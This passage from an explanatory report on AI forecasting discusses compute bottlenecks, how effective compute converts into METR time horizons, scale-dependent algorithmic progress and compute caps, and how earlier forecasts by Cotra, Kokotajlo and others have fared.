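2. Researchers find better methods by running experiments. In the long run, the efficiency of methods grows in proportion to the growth rate of experimental compute, and the constant of proportionality is r, the returns to research.
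3. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research computing both grew at steady exponential rates. Under the first two assumptions, this means that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always multiplies the time horizon by the same amount.
4. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because it slows both the training runs and the search for methods.

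They checked the third step on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same methods. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in time horizons. But most of those horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the largest models fell somewhat below the fitted line.

One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. It predicts a time horizon of one month in 2033, whereas extending the old trend gives 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the slowdown delays the one-month milestone by seven years.

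The size of the delay depends on the assumption that only compute limits research. An appendix relaxes this assumption by including labour as a second input. If compute and labour matter equally, r is 1, and both had been growing at the same rate, then halving the growth of compute while labour keeps growing leaves progress at about 63 percent of its old pace instead of 50 percent. AI systems could make research labour grow much faster, which would shrink the delay further.

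Recent algorithmic progress has not been strictly tied to growth in compute, since faster compute growth doesn't seem to explain the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that strong versions of the compute bottleneck argument are wrong, because extra labour seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. But Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a tighter limit later, and that methods would improve much more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

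Data could run short as well. In *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) expected ever-larger models to remain important only if developers could get more useful data and new algorithms could make good use of it. Otherwise, they expected small, specialised systems to dominate. A single yearly multiplier can't represent these conditions.

### What a tenfold gain buys

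If ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, the step from GPT-4 (1.60 units) to GPT-5 (2.65) is worth about 490 times as much effective compute. The same paper converts scores into time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × score − 4.58)

A gain of 0.39 units therefore makes the time horizon about 4.2 times as long. The estimate would be about 2.3 times based on the Llama 3.1 models alone, and about 6.3 times based on the Llama 2 models alone.

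The disagreement matters less if a forecaster takes the yearly rate and the conversion from compute to scores from the same source. The less compute affects scores, the more compute it would take to match the 0.30 units a year that came from better methods, but the forecast for methods is 0.30 units a year either way. Combining the 20-fold yearly gain implied by Llama 3.1 with the conversion implied by Llama 2 would raise the forecast to about 0.65 units a year.

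Equal percentage increases in the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

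The conversion of effective compute into ability is much less certain outside benchmarks. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because reinforcement learning works best with answers a computer can check, the same effective compute may improve models' programming more than their ability to choose a research direction.

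The AI Futures Project has tried to convert effective compute into something closer to practical value. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that it was unclear how long a time horizon AI would need to automate all of a company's coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts full automation in May 2028.

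The starting point is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the result by about a year.

### Tillman's two-way argument

If the value of past improvements depended on scale, a forecaster might expect slower progress once compute stops growing. Tillman argues in Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms (August 2026) that this dependence could also justify expecting faster progress.

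The case for slower progress comes from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. It estimated the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with growing training runs, a doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10^18 FLOP, a doubling about every 13 months. If the future resembles the past, progress with fixed compute should be slower than the usual estimates suggest. Without the Transformer, the doubling time would be far longer.

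But scale dependence also weakens the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Tillman suggests that each level of compute has its own set of possible improvements, which becomes available when training runs grow large enough. Researchers have already explored the improvements available at small scales, but nobody knows how many exist at larger scales or how valuable they are. An intelligence explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP might therefore produce many methods that don't work at 10^27. Tillman draws an analogy with people, whose brains are largely scaled-up primate brains but who can do many things no other primate can. Similarly, organising 10,000 people well brings greater gains than organising ten.

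The lower rate at fixed compute has better support than the analogy because it comes from experiments, although Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way. The analogy shows that large scale can create new possibilities, but not how many of them AI researchers would find, or how quickly. Scale dependence is therefore a good reason to lower the central estimate of a fixed-compute forecast somewhat and to widen its range on both sides.

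### Limits on training compute

Tillman also applies the argument to proposals for limiting training runs. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so it would also restrict research on algorithms. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would be as effective as a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, which is not far below the largest pre-training runs. If efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, it would be as effective as a run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

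Tillman concludes that a cap on compute would work better than its supporters expected, so the case for banning research is weaker. However, the 13-month figure comes from runs a million times smaller than the cap, and it covers only pre-training. Researchers under a cap would also know the methods already learned from larger runs. Regulators would need to measure progress near 10^24 FLOP before relying on the slower rate.

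The opposite policy looks harder to carry out. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project proposes raising the largest training runs from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic improvement. That would let compute keep growing about 4.6-fold a year. Tillman doubts that researchers could avoid finding better methods. For example, if nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM 100-fold at today's scale, and researchers would surely notice such a large advantage.

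### Forecasting directly from time horizons

Forecasters can avoid estimating algorithmic progress by extending a trend in capability. METR's time horizon is the most popular choice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months as of November 2026. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025.

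The doubling time itself has kept changing. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These rates soon lead to very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Time horizon after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours (about 7 working weeks) | 28,000 hours (about 14 working years) |
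| 7 months | 90 hours (about 2 working weeks) | 950 hours (about half a working year) |

METR's time horizon trend is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

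The trend doesn't show why horizons are growing, so it gives no warning when a cause is about to run out. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that the recent speed-up came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. They couldn't keep that up once it took most of their training compute, so on this view growth should soon have fallen back towards its old rate, but it sped up instead. Another cause, such as AI's own contribution to research, may have taken over. Even so, the case shows that a sensible account of the causes can predict worse than extending the trend in a straight line.

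The straight line can't continue forever if AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, because the time horizon must then at some point grow faster than any exponential. Kokotajlo's forecasts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* depended heavily on when this faster growth would start. Replacing the accelerating curve with a plain exponential moved his forecast for full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034.

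### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts based on computing power are older than modern machine learning. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used similar comparisons and predicted the late 2020s. Their prediction looks much more plausible now than it did for most of the years since they made it.

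Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" included algorithmic progress in its forecast. It estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford that much. Its median date for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. The report assumed that better methods would halve the necessary compute about every two and a half years, an efficiency gain of about 1.3 times a year. Hernandez and Brown had found a faster rate for image recognition, but Cotra assumed a slower one because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do.

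That caution was reasonable, but it seems to have been a mistake for the largest models. The assumed rate compounds to a fourfold gain in five years, compared with 41-fold at Gundlach and colleagues' rate and about 180-fold at Ho and colleagues'. The assumed rate is almost the same as the rate of 1.31 a year for very small training runs. Davidson's later model, which predicted human-level AI in 2040, also assumed slower improvement in compute and algorithms than what followed. Updating those inputs moved the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Only the inputs to these forecasts have proved wrong so far, since 2040 and 2050 are still ahead.

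Others overestimated how fast AI would progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone about 65 percent as fast as their scenario had predicted, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. The model behind the scenario had left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Fixing these and other problems had already moved the forecast date for automated coding three to five years later, a bigger change than any new evidence had caused.

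Direct extrapolation has done better over short periods. The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours. Extending the paper's trend of 0.55 units a year from October 2025 raises this to about 27 hours by November 2026, which matches METR's measurement for the best public models. The match is partly luck, because METR had changed its tasks and because starting from the fitted trend instead of GPT-5 would have given about 40 hours.

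In January 2026, Cotra predicted a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March a model had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to the original median.

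In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's detailed model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the model was wrong, though they haven't settled on an explanation. When they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold figure, the median date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on the same few months of data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if they used independent data. The February 2027 date also comes from unlikely runs of a model that had just failed, which is a reason to trust it less than the later dates.
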